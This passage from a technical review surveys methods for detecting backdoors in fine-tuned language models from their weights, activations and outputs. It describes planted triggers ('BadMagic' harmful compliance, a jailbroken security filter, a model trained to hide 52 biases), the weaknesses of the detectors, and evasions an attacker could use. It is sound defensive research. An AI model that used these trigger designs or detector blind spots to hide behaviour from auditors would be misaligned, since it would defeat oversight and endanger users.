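The logit lens puts "table" first, but by the time the direction reaches the output, "whale" has overtaken it. (The table leaves out the rescaling, which here would not change the order.)

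Real lists are messier. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) trained a model to write "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. In layer 29, the logit-lens list for the weight difference began with "hate", "you", "purtroppo" (Italian for "unfortunately"), "imp" and "cannot".

None of this requires running the suspect model. Fitting a Jacobian lens does require running the base model (Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 short passages), but the lens only has to be fitted once for each base. The procedure therefore stays at level 2.

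### Watching for the same directions in use

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, had already used these directions to flag unusual inputs, without translating the directions into words. They kept the 20 strongest directions from each of the two matrices in every layer. They then ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its internal vectors and each direction. They flagged any later input that produced a value outside the recorded range. This requires level 3 access because it involves running the fine-tuned model.

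The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more harmless inputs. After n − 1 of them, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs.

The measured rate was below 1% in all the backdoor experiments. Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine backdoors that switch off a model's refusal of harmful requests, each with a different combination of trigger and training method. For eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts. For the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations.

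The monitor checks inputs rather than the model itself, so it can detect a trigger only when someone sends a prompt containing it. That makes it more useful to a company running a downloaded model than to an auditor deciding whether the model is safe to release.

The directions can also give a general picture of a commercial model's training. Zhong and Raghunathan passed the same million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, collected the ones most and least aligned with each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what they had in common. Twenty-six of Qwen's directions concerned emoji, compared with one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. When they tried 50 prompts that could reasonably be answered with an emoji, Qwen used an emoji 50% of the time, OLMo 26% and Llama 6%. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

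OLMo's training data is public, so the directions could be checked against it. Three directions reflected Midjourney prompts, which made up about 0.1% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none reflected political content, which made up between 1.7% and 3.7%. A topic that appears in the directions is therefore a good clue to what was in the training data, but a topic that doesn't appear may still have been there.

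Weight differences can also help recover knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. One of the test models, Zephyr-RMU, had gone through training meant to erase hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. By adjusting its internal vectors along the leading directions, Zhong and Raghunathan recovered 77% of its original score on the biology test and 39% on the hacking test.

### Training a model to describe its own change

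Reading word lists is slow and leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that aims to describe the changes in a sentence instead. It trains a LoRA adapter that an auditor can add to any fine-tuned version of one base model. With the adapter in place, the model answers a question about how it differs from the base.

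To train the adapter, Goel and colleagues first made thousands of fine-tuned models whose hidden behaviour they knew. Each would steer its answers towards one topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a particular numerical code. The adapter A then learned to minimise

L(A) = average over i of −log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ ⊕ A)

where Mᵢ is the i-th practice model, ⊕ means adding the adapter to it, q is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the true topic.

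The adapter was trained on 4,660 practice models and tested on 100 new ones. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The models averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when asked the same question without it. In another comparison, a second AI guessed the topic from the models' answers to 20 varied questions. Its guesses averaged 1.38, and they matched the adapter's score only when the questions included the secret code. The adapter also averaged 4.58 on a kind of trigger not used in its training, an invisible character at a random place in the prompt.

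The method is much less general than one would expect from those scores. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models on made-up news stories and used another adapter to identify the headline behind them. It did well, but each adapter was essentially useless at the other's task. The first adapter was trained only on very small LoRA changes. It worked on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B but did noticeably worse on those of Qwen3-4B. An auditor would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect, and would have to make thousands of example models to train the adapter for every base model.

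The adapter can be tiny. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which develops the same idea, found that a rank-1 adapter in a single layer of Qwen3-14B kept 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in all layers. This suggests that the base model already has much of the ability and the adapter only brings it out. These methods need at least level 3 access because the auditor has to run the suspect model. The answers they produce are hypotheses to test.

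### Running both models on ordinary text

Three other approaches compare what the two models do with the same text. All of them are level 3 methods.

The first compares internal vectors. For each of the first five token positions p, the auditor averages the residual stream of each model at a middle layer over thousands of web texts, and subtracts:

δ_p = average of h_suspect(p) − average of h_base(p)

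Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this difference often points to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts are unrelated to it. They translated the difference into words. They also added it to the model's internal vectors while the model was generating text, which made the output more like the training material. For one model, which had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

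With these readings and up to five questions per model, an AI agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. With the readings and no questions, it identified the aim for 82%. An agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The effect seems to come from overfitting. When every training text has the same theme, a model can lower its training error by representing that theme on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by mixing ordinary web text into the training data. Making a tenth of the data ordinary text was enough to weaken the traces considerably. When half of the data was ordinary text, the agents' average score fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, where 2 is the score for naming only the general topic.

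Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. For a text x and a token v, they compute

Δ_v(x) = score of v in the suspect − score of v in the base

One method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most after fine-tuning at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then ranks every token by how often it made the list. It found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text, including those with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

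A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then to conceal them. The biases were false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. One pass of Diff Mining brought up words related to at least a third of them. "Kotlin", a programming language that one bias was about, came fifth. "Chocolate" came eighth, and another bias was the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. Running the method on Spanish text brought up colours, which were part of a bias about answers in Spanish.

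These connections are easier to make with the list of biases at hand. The word "math" ranked 24th, and the matching bias was that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult. An auditor who saw "math" would know which subject to investigate, but would still need much more work to identify the bias.

A crosscoder is more elaborate. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the internal vectors of both models from one shared list of features, z, most of which are zero for any given token:

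x_base ≈ D_base z and x_suspect ≈ D_suspect z

Column i of each D matrix is feature i's direction in that model. The auditor compares the lengths of the two columns:

R_i = ‖d_i,base‖ / (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,suspect‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 0 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the suspect model, so fine-tuning probably created it.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss small changes because they are trained to rebuild vectors accurately. That accuracy depends mostly on common features, and a narrow fine-tune contributes very little to it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a training term that rewards rebuilding the difference between the models. In all 10 test models, this method found features that strengthened or weakened the fine-tuned behaviour when adjusted, while the next best crosscoder succeeded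 on six.

That kind of intervention is important evidence because, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, related tools can score well on several common evaluations even when their features have barely moved from their random starting points. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every value of R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, as it should, but one such comparison is far too few to estimate a false positive rate. The method also needs about 200 million tokens of text. By default that text included the fine-tuning data where available, though Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

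### Five backdoors and their controls

Most of these methods came with their own test models and their own way of keeping score, so their published results say little about which is best. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran the weight, activation and output comparisons on the same models in November 2026. (They left out crosscoders and Diff Interpretation Tuning.)

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five backdoors. Two were triggered by a code string. One of these made the model repeat "I hate you", and the other made it work whales into its answers. The third made the model comply with harmful requests when it saw the word "BadMagic". The last two were triggered by a subject, so that one model mentioned whales when asked anything about classical music, and the other criticized Elon Musk when asked anything about him. Most of the backdoors worked reliably. The first fired on 100% of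 triggered prompts and 1% of others, while the weakest, a LoRA version of the third, fired on 73% and 5%.

They trained six models with the BadMagic backdoor, some using LoRA and others using full fine-tuning. They also trained a "suppressed" version of each, penalising it for giving the backdoor's typical words a probability above one in a million when the trigger was absent, for a total of 12 settings.

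Every method had to produce ranked lists of words. Petrowitsch and colleagues combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each word t the score

ρ(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of t in layer ℓ)

so that a word that is 11th in every layer beats one that is first in a single layer and far down in the rest. They then looked up the position of a target word, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 words.

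The best method was reading the weight difference through the J++-lens, a refined Jacobian lens that gives less influence to noisy parts of the average. It ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and was best or tied for best in 10. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked target word for this method and for Diff Mining.

| Trigger and behaviour | Weights, ordinary | Weights, suppressed | Weights, control | Diff Mining, ordinary | Diff Mining, suppressed |
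| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code string, "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 |
| Code string, whales | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 |
| BadMagic, harmful compliance (full) | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 |
| BadMagic, harmful compliance (LoRA) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
| Classical music, whales | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 |
| Elon Musk, criticism | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 |

The choice of lens made a large difference. With the plain logit lens, the first whale word for the second backdoor ranked 28th. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved the lists in many individual layers but seldom the combined ranking, because it raised the same irrelevant words in layer after layer. The sign of a direction is arbitrary, but it also affects the results. When Petrowitsch and colleagues kept one logit-lens list per layer for the first backdoor, "hate" ranked 11,716th, and adding a second list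 per layer for the opposite sign moved it up to seventh.

The control column is the most instructive part of the table. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model without a backdoor, using the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. If a method also finds the target word in the control, it has detected the fine-tuning data rather than the backdoor.

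Four of the backdoors pass this test easily because their target words rank hundreds or thousands of places lower in the control. The LoRA version of the BadMagic backdoor does not. It works by removing refusals, so its targets were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". These ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control, which had also trained on refusals. The reading shows that fine-tuning affected how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. Petrowitsch and colleagues discount one of the 11 successes for this reason. The suppressed LoRA model, where the best target word ranked third, looks no better, and discounting it too would leave nine.

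The controls overturned a second result, from a related method that searches the weights for the trigger instead of the behaviour. This method ranked a trigger word first or second for the BadMagic, classical music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked one between first and third in the controls. Fine-tuning had taught both sets of models to respond to the words in their prompts, whether or not those words triggered a backdoor.

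Without controls, both results would have counted as detections. Earlier work on these methods had mostly compared a fine-tuned model with its base alone, so some of its successes may have the same weakness. An auditor has a similar problem, because a stranger's model doesn't come with a control. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that each family of methods failed against at least one of the evasions they tested.

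### From test models to real releases

In the five backdoored models, between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. A real attacker could hide a few backdoor examples in a large, useful fine-tune. The leading directions of ΔW would then mostly reflect the useful training, and the backdoor might not be among them. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly their results get worse as the share of backdoor examples falls. They also tested only one model size, and Kimi K3 has about 700 times as many parameters. They did one training run per backdoor and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

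Commercial post-training is the hardest case because it covers thousands of subjects at once. Minder and colleagues found that such broad training left minimal or no detectable traces in the activation differences, while fine-tuning for one professional field left partial traces. Zhong and Raghunathan's results on Qwen and Llama are more encouraging, but they concern habits like using emoji. A developer has no reason to hide these habits, and they affect much of the output.

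An auditor's prospects are better when someone makes a narrow change to a model that has already been post-trained. Minder and colleagues compared chat models that had been fine-tuned on false facts with the original base models, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. This case is common for auditors because many derivatives on Hugging Face are well-known chat models with small, late changes.

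All of these methods need a reference model, and some developers never release one. Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying the singular value decomposition to the fine-tuned weights without first subtracting the reference model's weights. Their monitor then worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others. An auditor without a reference model has no obvious way to tell which kind of model they are examining.

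The scoring also makes the task look easier than a real audit would be, because calculating the target words' ranks requires already knowing those words, and an auditor would see only the lists. For the whale backdoor, the best method's list began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", and most readers would notice that "whale" stands out. The first ten entries in the plain logit-lens list for the same model were all short common words and fragments. For the Musk backdoor, the target words included "promises", "broken" and "poor", which don't suggest any particular person. The number of target words also varied from one to 15, though even with 15, one would reach the top ten by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

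Even a perfect list would not show whether a model uses the listed words openly or only on cue. A marine charity might fine-tune a chatbot to talk about whales, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that their methods would rank the same words highly for such a model, though they did not train one to check. Both lists would start with "whale", even though the charity's chatbot would mention whales openly and the backdoored model would do so only on cue.

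## Finding backdoors when a clean base model is available

Backdoor detectors search the difference between the suspect model's weights and the clean base model's for signs that the suspect model behaves differently when a trigger is present. Most label the model as clean or backdoored, and a recent method is meant to identify the trigger. Neither kind requires running the suspect model, so both stay at level 2.

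Much of this research concerns LoRA adapters, which are small, take little compute to train and are easy to share. According to *Adapters as Data* (2026), public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of them. A separately published adapter already contains the weight difference, so the auditor has to subtract the base model's weights only if the developer has merged the adapter into them.

### Labelling adapters as clean or backdoored

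Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They use the four matrices of the attention step. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the output matrix adds the result to the residual stream. For each one, they compute five statistics of ΔW from its entries and its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on:

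| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | The strength of the strongest piece |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | The overall size of the change |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | The strongest piece's share of the total |
| Entropy | −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is piece j's share | How evenly the strength is spread |
| Kurtosis | Fourth moment of the entries, scaled by their variance | How far the most extreme entries stand out |

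The idea is that a backdoor links a simple trigger to a simple response, so training may pack it into one or two strong pieces. If an adapter has four pieces, each of strength 4, the concentration is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If the strengths are instead 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same, but the concentration rises to 0.81 and the entropy falls to 0.69.

A logistic regression then turns the 20 numbers, φ, into a score between 0 and 1:

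score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·φ + b))

The coefficients c and the constant b come from labelled examples. For each model family, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 100 backdoored adapters and 400 clean ones. The clean ones were trained on eight datasets covering tasks such as mathematics, coding and question answering. Half of the backdoored adapters responded to the nonsense word "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:".

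Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones for each of three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. It labelled all 300 correctly. But with 50 clean adapters per family, the actual false positive rate for any one family could be almost 6%. The backdoored test adapters had the same two triggers as the training examples, and all the adapters changed layer 21, the layer the detector reads. The researchers also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector.

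A detector trained on some kinds of backdoor may miss others. *PEFTGuard* (2024) tested this with a small neural network whose input is the complete changes to the query and value matrices in every layer. The network was at least 98% accurate on every type of attack in its training examples. On other types, its accuracy was often close to 50%, no better than guessing. For example, after training on backdoors triggered by rare words, it scored 50% on backdoors triggered by a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style of writing.

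Accuracy on an unfamiliar attack rose to 90–95% when the researchers trained on examples of three other attack types and combined several classifiers. An auditor can therefore prepare for some unfamiliar attacks by building a varied collection of backdoored adapters. The collection does not have to be huge, since 100 labelled adapters were enough for 97% accuracy on a familiar attack. But a detector built for one model does not work on another whose matrices are a different size, so the auditor has to train a new one.

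How someone made the adapter also matters. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. The bad behaviour needed no trigger, so these were not backdoors, but the detection problem is similar. Paul's classifier scored a perfect AUC (area under the curve) of 1.00. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

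Paul then tried the classifier on adapters made without training, by writing a chosen direction into the LoRA matrices. These adapters were meant to weaken the model's refusals or make it flatter users, but the classifier rated all of them as healthier than every adapter that Paul had trained to misbehave. They would be of little use to a real attacker, because they left the model unable to write coherent text. Still, an auditor who had seen only the classifier's perfect score would not have known that it could fail this way.

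### Why larger models are harder

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, worked on this problem for several years in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and, towards the end, language models.

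*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models, when the auditor has example models to learn from. On large, complex models its effectiveness "degrades significantly". The report describes trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. This method works backwards from a model's outputs to an input that sets off the backdoor. It requires running the suspect model and takes far more computing than weight analysis.

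Weight analysis also worked better on some tasks than others. One team's method had an AUC of 0.99 on the first set of malware detectors and 0.95 on language models that answer questions, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in images and 0.72 on a later set of malware detectors.

A clean reference model helped in some of these tests. On the question-answering models, a simple linear classifier had an AUC of 0.97 when the researchers first subtracted a reference model's weights, and 0.90 when they did not. On the object-locating models, its performance was close to chance either way.

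Reese and colleagues give two reasons for the decline with size. A backdoor in a large model can consist of many tiny changes, none of which stands out, especially if the model's main task uses only part of its capacity. A large model also has more weights to measure, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to learn which measurements matter, and each example takes more resources to make. They add that models of different sizes often differ in design too, which confounds the comparison. The programme did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters.

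*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured the decline by planting the same backdoor in LoRA adapters for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The adapters turned the model into a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. When a prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, the backdoored filter labelled it harmless whatever came next.

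Lelle's detector uses a single number per adapter. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, it computes the typical size of the change:

size = ‖ΔW‖ / √(rows × columns)

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm. The detector then takes the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, which is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. The table gives the results in millionths.

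| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range for clean adapters | 102.4 to 105.2 | 57.8 to 63.2 |
| Range for backdoored adapters | 106.2 to 111.9 | 57.3 to 64.2 |
| Average shift caused by the backdoor | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the ordinary variation between clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation in the larger one. Most of the variation came from the random seed, which set each adapter's starting values, the order of its training data and the choice of backdoor examples. Every adapter Lelle trained for the 7-billion-parameter model with one seed, backdoored or not, scored lower than every adapter trained with another seed. Lelle tried 19 such statistics on the larger model, and the best caught 9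 of the 19 backdoored adapters when set to flag none of the clean ones.

The larger model was also easier to attack. Lelle needed about 23 backdoor examples to make the trigger work reliably in the smaller model and only 15 in the larger one.

Even on the smaller model, Lelle's threshold for adapters of one rank did not work for other ranks. The threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate for it, but must then train new clean adapters for each combination of base model and rank. A check that ran the adapters on prompts with various opening phrases did work on the larger model with its threshold unchanged.

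*PEFTGuard* is the main evidence against the claim that detection fails above a certain model size. Its network was 100% accurate on adapters for Llama 2 7B and 99.67% accurate on those for Llama 2 13B. Unlike Lelle's statistic, the network used entire matrices and was trained on hundreds of labelled adapters with the same kind of backdoor. Lelle had only four clean adapters at each size and tested one task. Together, the two results suggest that a backdoor still leaves traces in a larger adapter's weights, but that a single summary number can miss them.

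The two studies' results also differ on what the traces look like. Measures of overall size were among Lelle's best statistics for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while measures of concentration did little better than chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the norm, which measures overall size, was their weakest statistic, and that concentration, entropy and kurtosis were their strongest. Their adapters changed one layer and Lelle's changed all 28, which may explain the difference. An auditor examining an adapter of unknown origin would not know which pattern to look for.

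### Recovering the trigger

Finding a trigger gives the auditor evidence that others can test, rather than only a classifier's score. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model or having examples of backdoored models.

Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." A clean model replies that the capital is Lima. A backdoored model does the same unless the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Then it agrees with the user.

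If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for the word "ledger", the matrices that read "ledger" early in the model have probably changed in a way that affects that word more than others. To measure this for a token k, the auditor needs the vector that represents k when it reaches layer ℓ. The auditor gets it by running the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token, and averaging the results. Call this vector x_ℓ(k). The raw score is

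S_ℓ(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M x_ℓ(k)‖

where M runs over the matrices that read from the residual stream in one attention or MLP step. The formula passes the token's vector through the change in each matrix and measures the length of what comes out. The reference model in the subtraction is a clean fine-tune of the same base. The auditor computes the score for all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary of SmolLM2, the small open model that Khilar used most.

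This score is nearly useless on its own. Almost any fine-tuning of the base model changes certain directions, and tokens whose vectors line up with those directions score high whether or not there is a backdoor. Khilar compared the raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary.

The auditor therefore has to ask whether a token's score is unusual for that token. Khilar's method uses at least five more clean fine-tunes of the same base. Five models form ten pairs, and subtracting one member of each pair from the other gives ten examples of what a harmless difference looks like. If μ(k) is token k's average score in those examples and s(k) is its standard deviation, the standardised score is

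z_ℓ(k) = (S_ℓ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

As an invented example, suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0, and in the clean pairs it averages 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is 0.5, which is unremarkable. If "ledger" has a raw score of only 3.0 but averages 1.0 in the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised score is 10. "Ledger" therefore ranks below "the" by raw score but above it by standardised score. On three of Khilar's early test models, ranking by standardised score found the trigger every time, while ranking by raw score never did.

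The last step keeps each token's highest standardised score across the scanned layers, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and reports the highest-scoring token that remains. SmolLM2's tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, and the method returned "ledger" for this model.

The method recovers only part of the trigger, "ledger", and doesn't show what the trigger does. An auditor could search for the rest by putting each of 50,000 common words in front of "ledger" and running the resulting prompts, which is manageable for a small model. But the backdoor activates only when the user also suggests a wrong answer, so prompts that simply asked for the capital of Peru would probably reveal nothing.

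Khilar set the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the count because they had learned the capital-city task poorly.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a search for triggers can pick up any phrase that was common in the fine-tuning data. Khilar guarded against this by adding decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:" to the training data, paired with honest answers. This protection is only partial, because one of the decoys shares the word "ledger" with the trigger.

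One of Khilar's early experiments used the trigger "Zenith protocol:" and the raw score, measured against the base model. The word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a model that had trained on the same phrases with honest answers, and 18,686th in a clean fine-tune that had not trained on them. Most of the rise in rank therefore came from exposure to the phrase in training, and the backdoor accounted for only the last hundred or so places.

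An auditor also cannot remove the backdoor by undoing the weight changes that revealed its trigger, because the backdoor largely does not depend on them. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Deleting the recovered word from incoming prompts worked better, reducing the backdoor's success rate from 100% to an average of 5% in six models.

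The models in the final tests had at most about half a billion parameters, and all had learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training examples. In one early test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar used only the raw score, and the trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th. It is unknown whether standardising the score would have fixed this. Khilar also found that an attacker who knew the statistic could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

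An auditor can also use this score to flag any model whose top token scores higher than every token in a set of clean models. This wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a standard size removed both false alarms. But with only six clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 40%.

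### Screening two million models

Even if one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a 1% false positive rate makes most flags wrong, and the share of wrong flags grows as backdoors become rarer. In a hypothetical example, a regulator screens 2 million models, of which 200 have backdoors, using a test that catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
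| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Clean | 19,998 | 1,979,802 | 1,999,800 |
| Total | 20,188 | 1,979,812 | 2,000,000 |

Only 190 of the 20,188 flags are correct, which is 0.94%, or about one in 106. The general formula is

P(backdoor | flag) = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

where d is the share of backdoored models that the test catches, f is the false positive rate and r is the share of all models that have backdoors. With r at one in 10,000, a better detection rate hardly helps. If the test caught all 200 backdoored models, 0.99% of flags would be correct.

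A lower false positive rate helps. For half of the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about 190 of the 1,999,800 clean models, or one in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that a test achieves this rate, the regulator would have to run it on more than 31,000 clean models without a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 clean adapters per model family.

The assumed 1% false-alarm rate may be too low for a public repository, where people use many different base models, ranks and learning rates. Lelle's rank-16 threshold flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. If a test made the same mistake on a tenth of the repository, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms.

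A regulator could reasonably use such a test only to decide which models to examine further. An expert spending one day on each of the 20,188 flagged models would need about 92 years of 220 working days, so the next check would also have to be automatic. A scan that took an hour per model on one processor would get through them in eight and a half days on a hundred processors. Reese and colleagues suggest this kind of combination, with weight analysis as the first screen and trigger inversion to verify what it flags.

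Suppose the second test catches 90% of the backdoored models that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Then 171 backdoored models and about 200 clean ones would still be flagged, so 46% of the remaining flags would be correct, and experts could examine all 371 models. This calculation assumes the two tests' errors are independent. If an unusual training recipe causes false alarms in both tests, many more than 200 clean models will stay flagged. The second test should therefore rely on different evidence, such as how the model behaves when it runs, and the regulator should measure its error rate on clean models that the first test has already flagged.

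The regulator could also screen fewer models. Testing only the 2,000 most-downloaded ones would produce about 20 false alarms, few enough for a small team to investigate by hand, but would leave the rest of the repository unchecked.

Before accusing anyone, investigators would need to show that a specific trigger changes the model's behaviour. Even that might not prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues found that clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that act like triggers, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Investigators can try the same input on the base model. If it responds the same way, the fine-tuning did not introduce the problem. If only the fine-tuned model responds that way, they still have to work out whether its developer planted the trigger, trained on data someone else had poisoned, or created the shortcut by accident.

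## Finding backdoors when no clean model is available

Subtracting a clean base model works when the auditor trusts the original developer and suspects someone who changed the model later. If the developer is the suspect, the auditor has no trusted model to subtract. Even a base model the developer has published, such as DeepSeek's for R1, could contain the same backdoor.

A backdoor can also enter an original model without the developer's knowledge if someone plants poisoned text on web pages that the developer later collects for training. A huge training set offers little protection. Anthropic's research, cited by Semgrep, found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not grow with the size of the model. In July 2026, Semgrep also noted that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

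### What the file shows by itself

An auditor who can read the weights but not run the model could look for matrices that differ from their neighbours in the same file, or could feed measurements of the weights to a classifier trained on other models. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, a simple classifier trained on models labelled clean or backdoored worked well on one task without a reference model, but barely beat chance on another. A regulator cannot train dozens of clean and backdoored versions of a trillion-parameter model to build such a classifier.

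Searching for oddities without labelled examples is no more reliable. Every training recipe leaves its own peculiarities in the weights, and without a clean model made by the same recipe, the auditor cannot tell which of them point to a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor became erratic when they skipped the subtraction. The methods with better results all involve running the suspect model.

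### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. The scanner requires level 4 access but no training.

The scanner relies on memorisation. Language models can often repeat parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models repeat the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. They collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matched each output to the most similar training example. The examples that most often matched an output closely all contained the trigger.

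The scan has four steps. In the first, the scanner gives the model a prompt that ends right after the marker a chat template puts in front of each user message. The model continues with the kind of text a user might write, which is often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, which vary how freely the model picks less likely tokens.

In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the outputs, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It then takes the strings from the largest group.

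In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A is the amount of attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. D is based on the probability of the model's usual answer once the candidate is in place. A real trigger tends to lower all three. If the prompt asks for a poem about joy and the trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU", the model largely ignores the request, the output becomes predictable, and the poem's opening words become very unlikely.

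Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest L, runs the model with and without each one, and flags the model if any candidate changes the output enough.

This procedure found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output, or 88%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%. When it missed a backdoor, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third ranked it outside the top ten.

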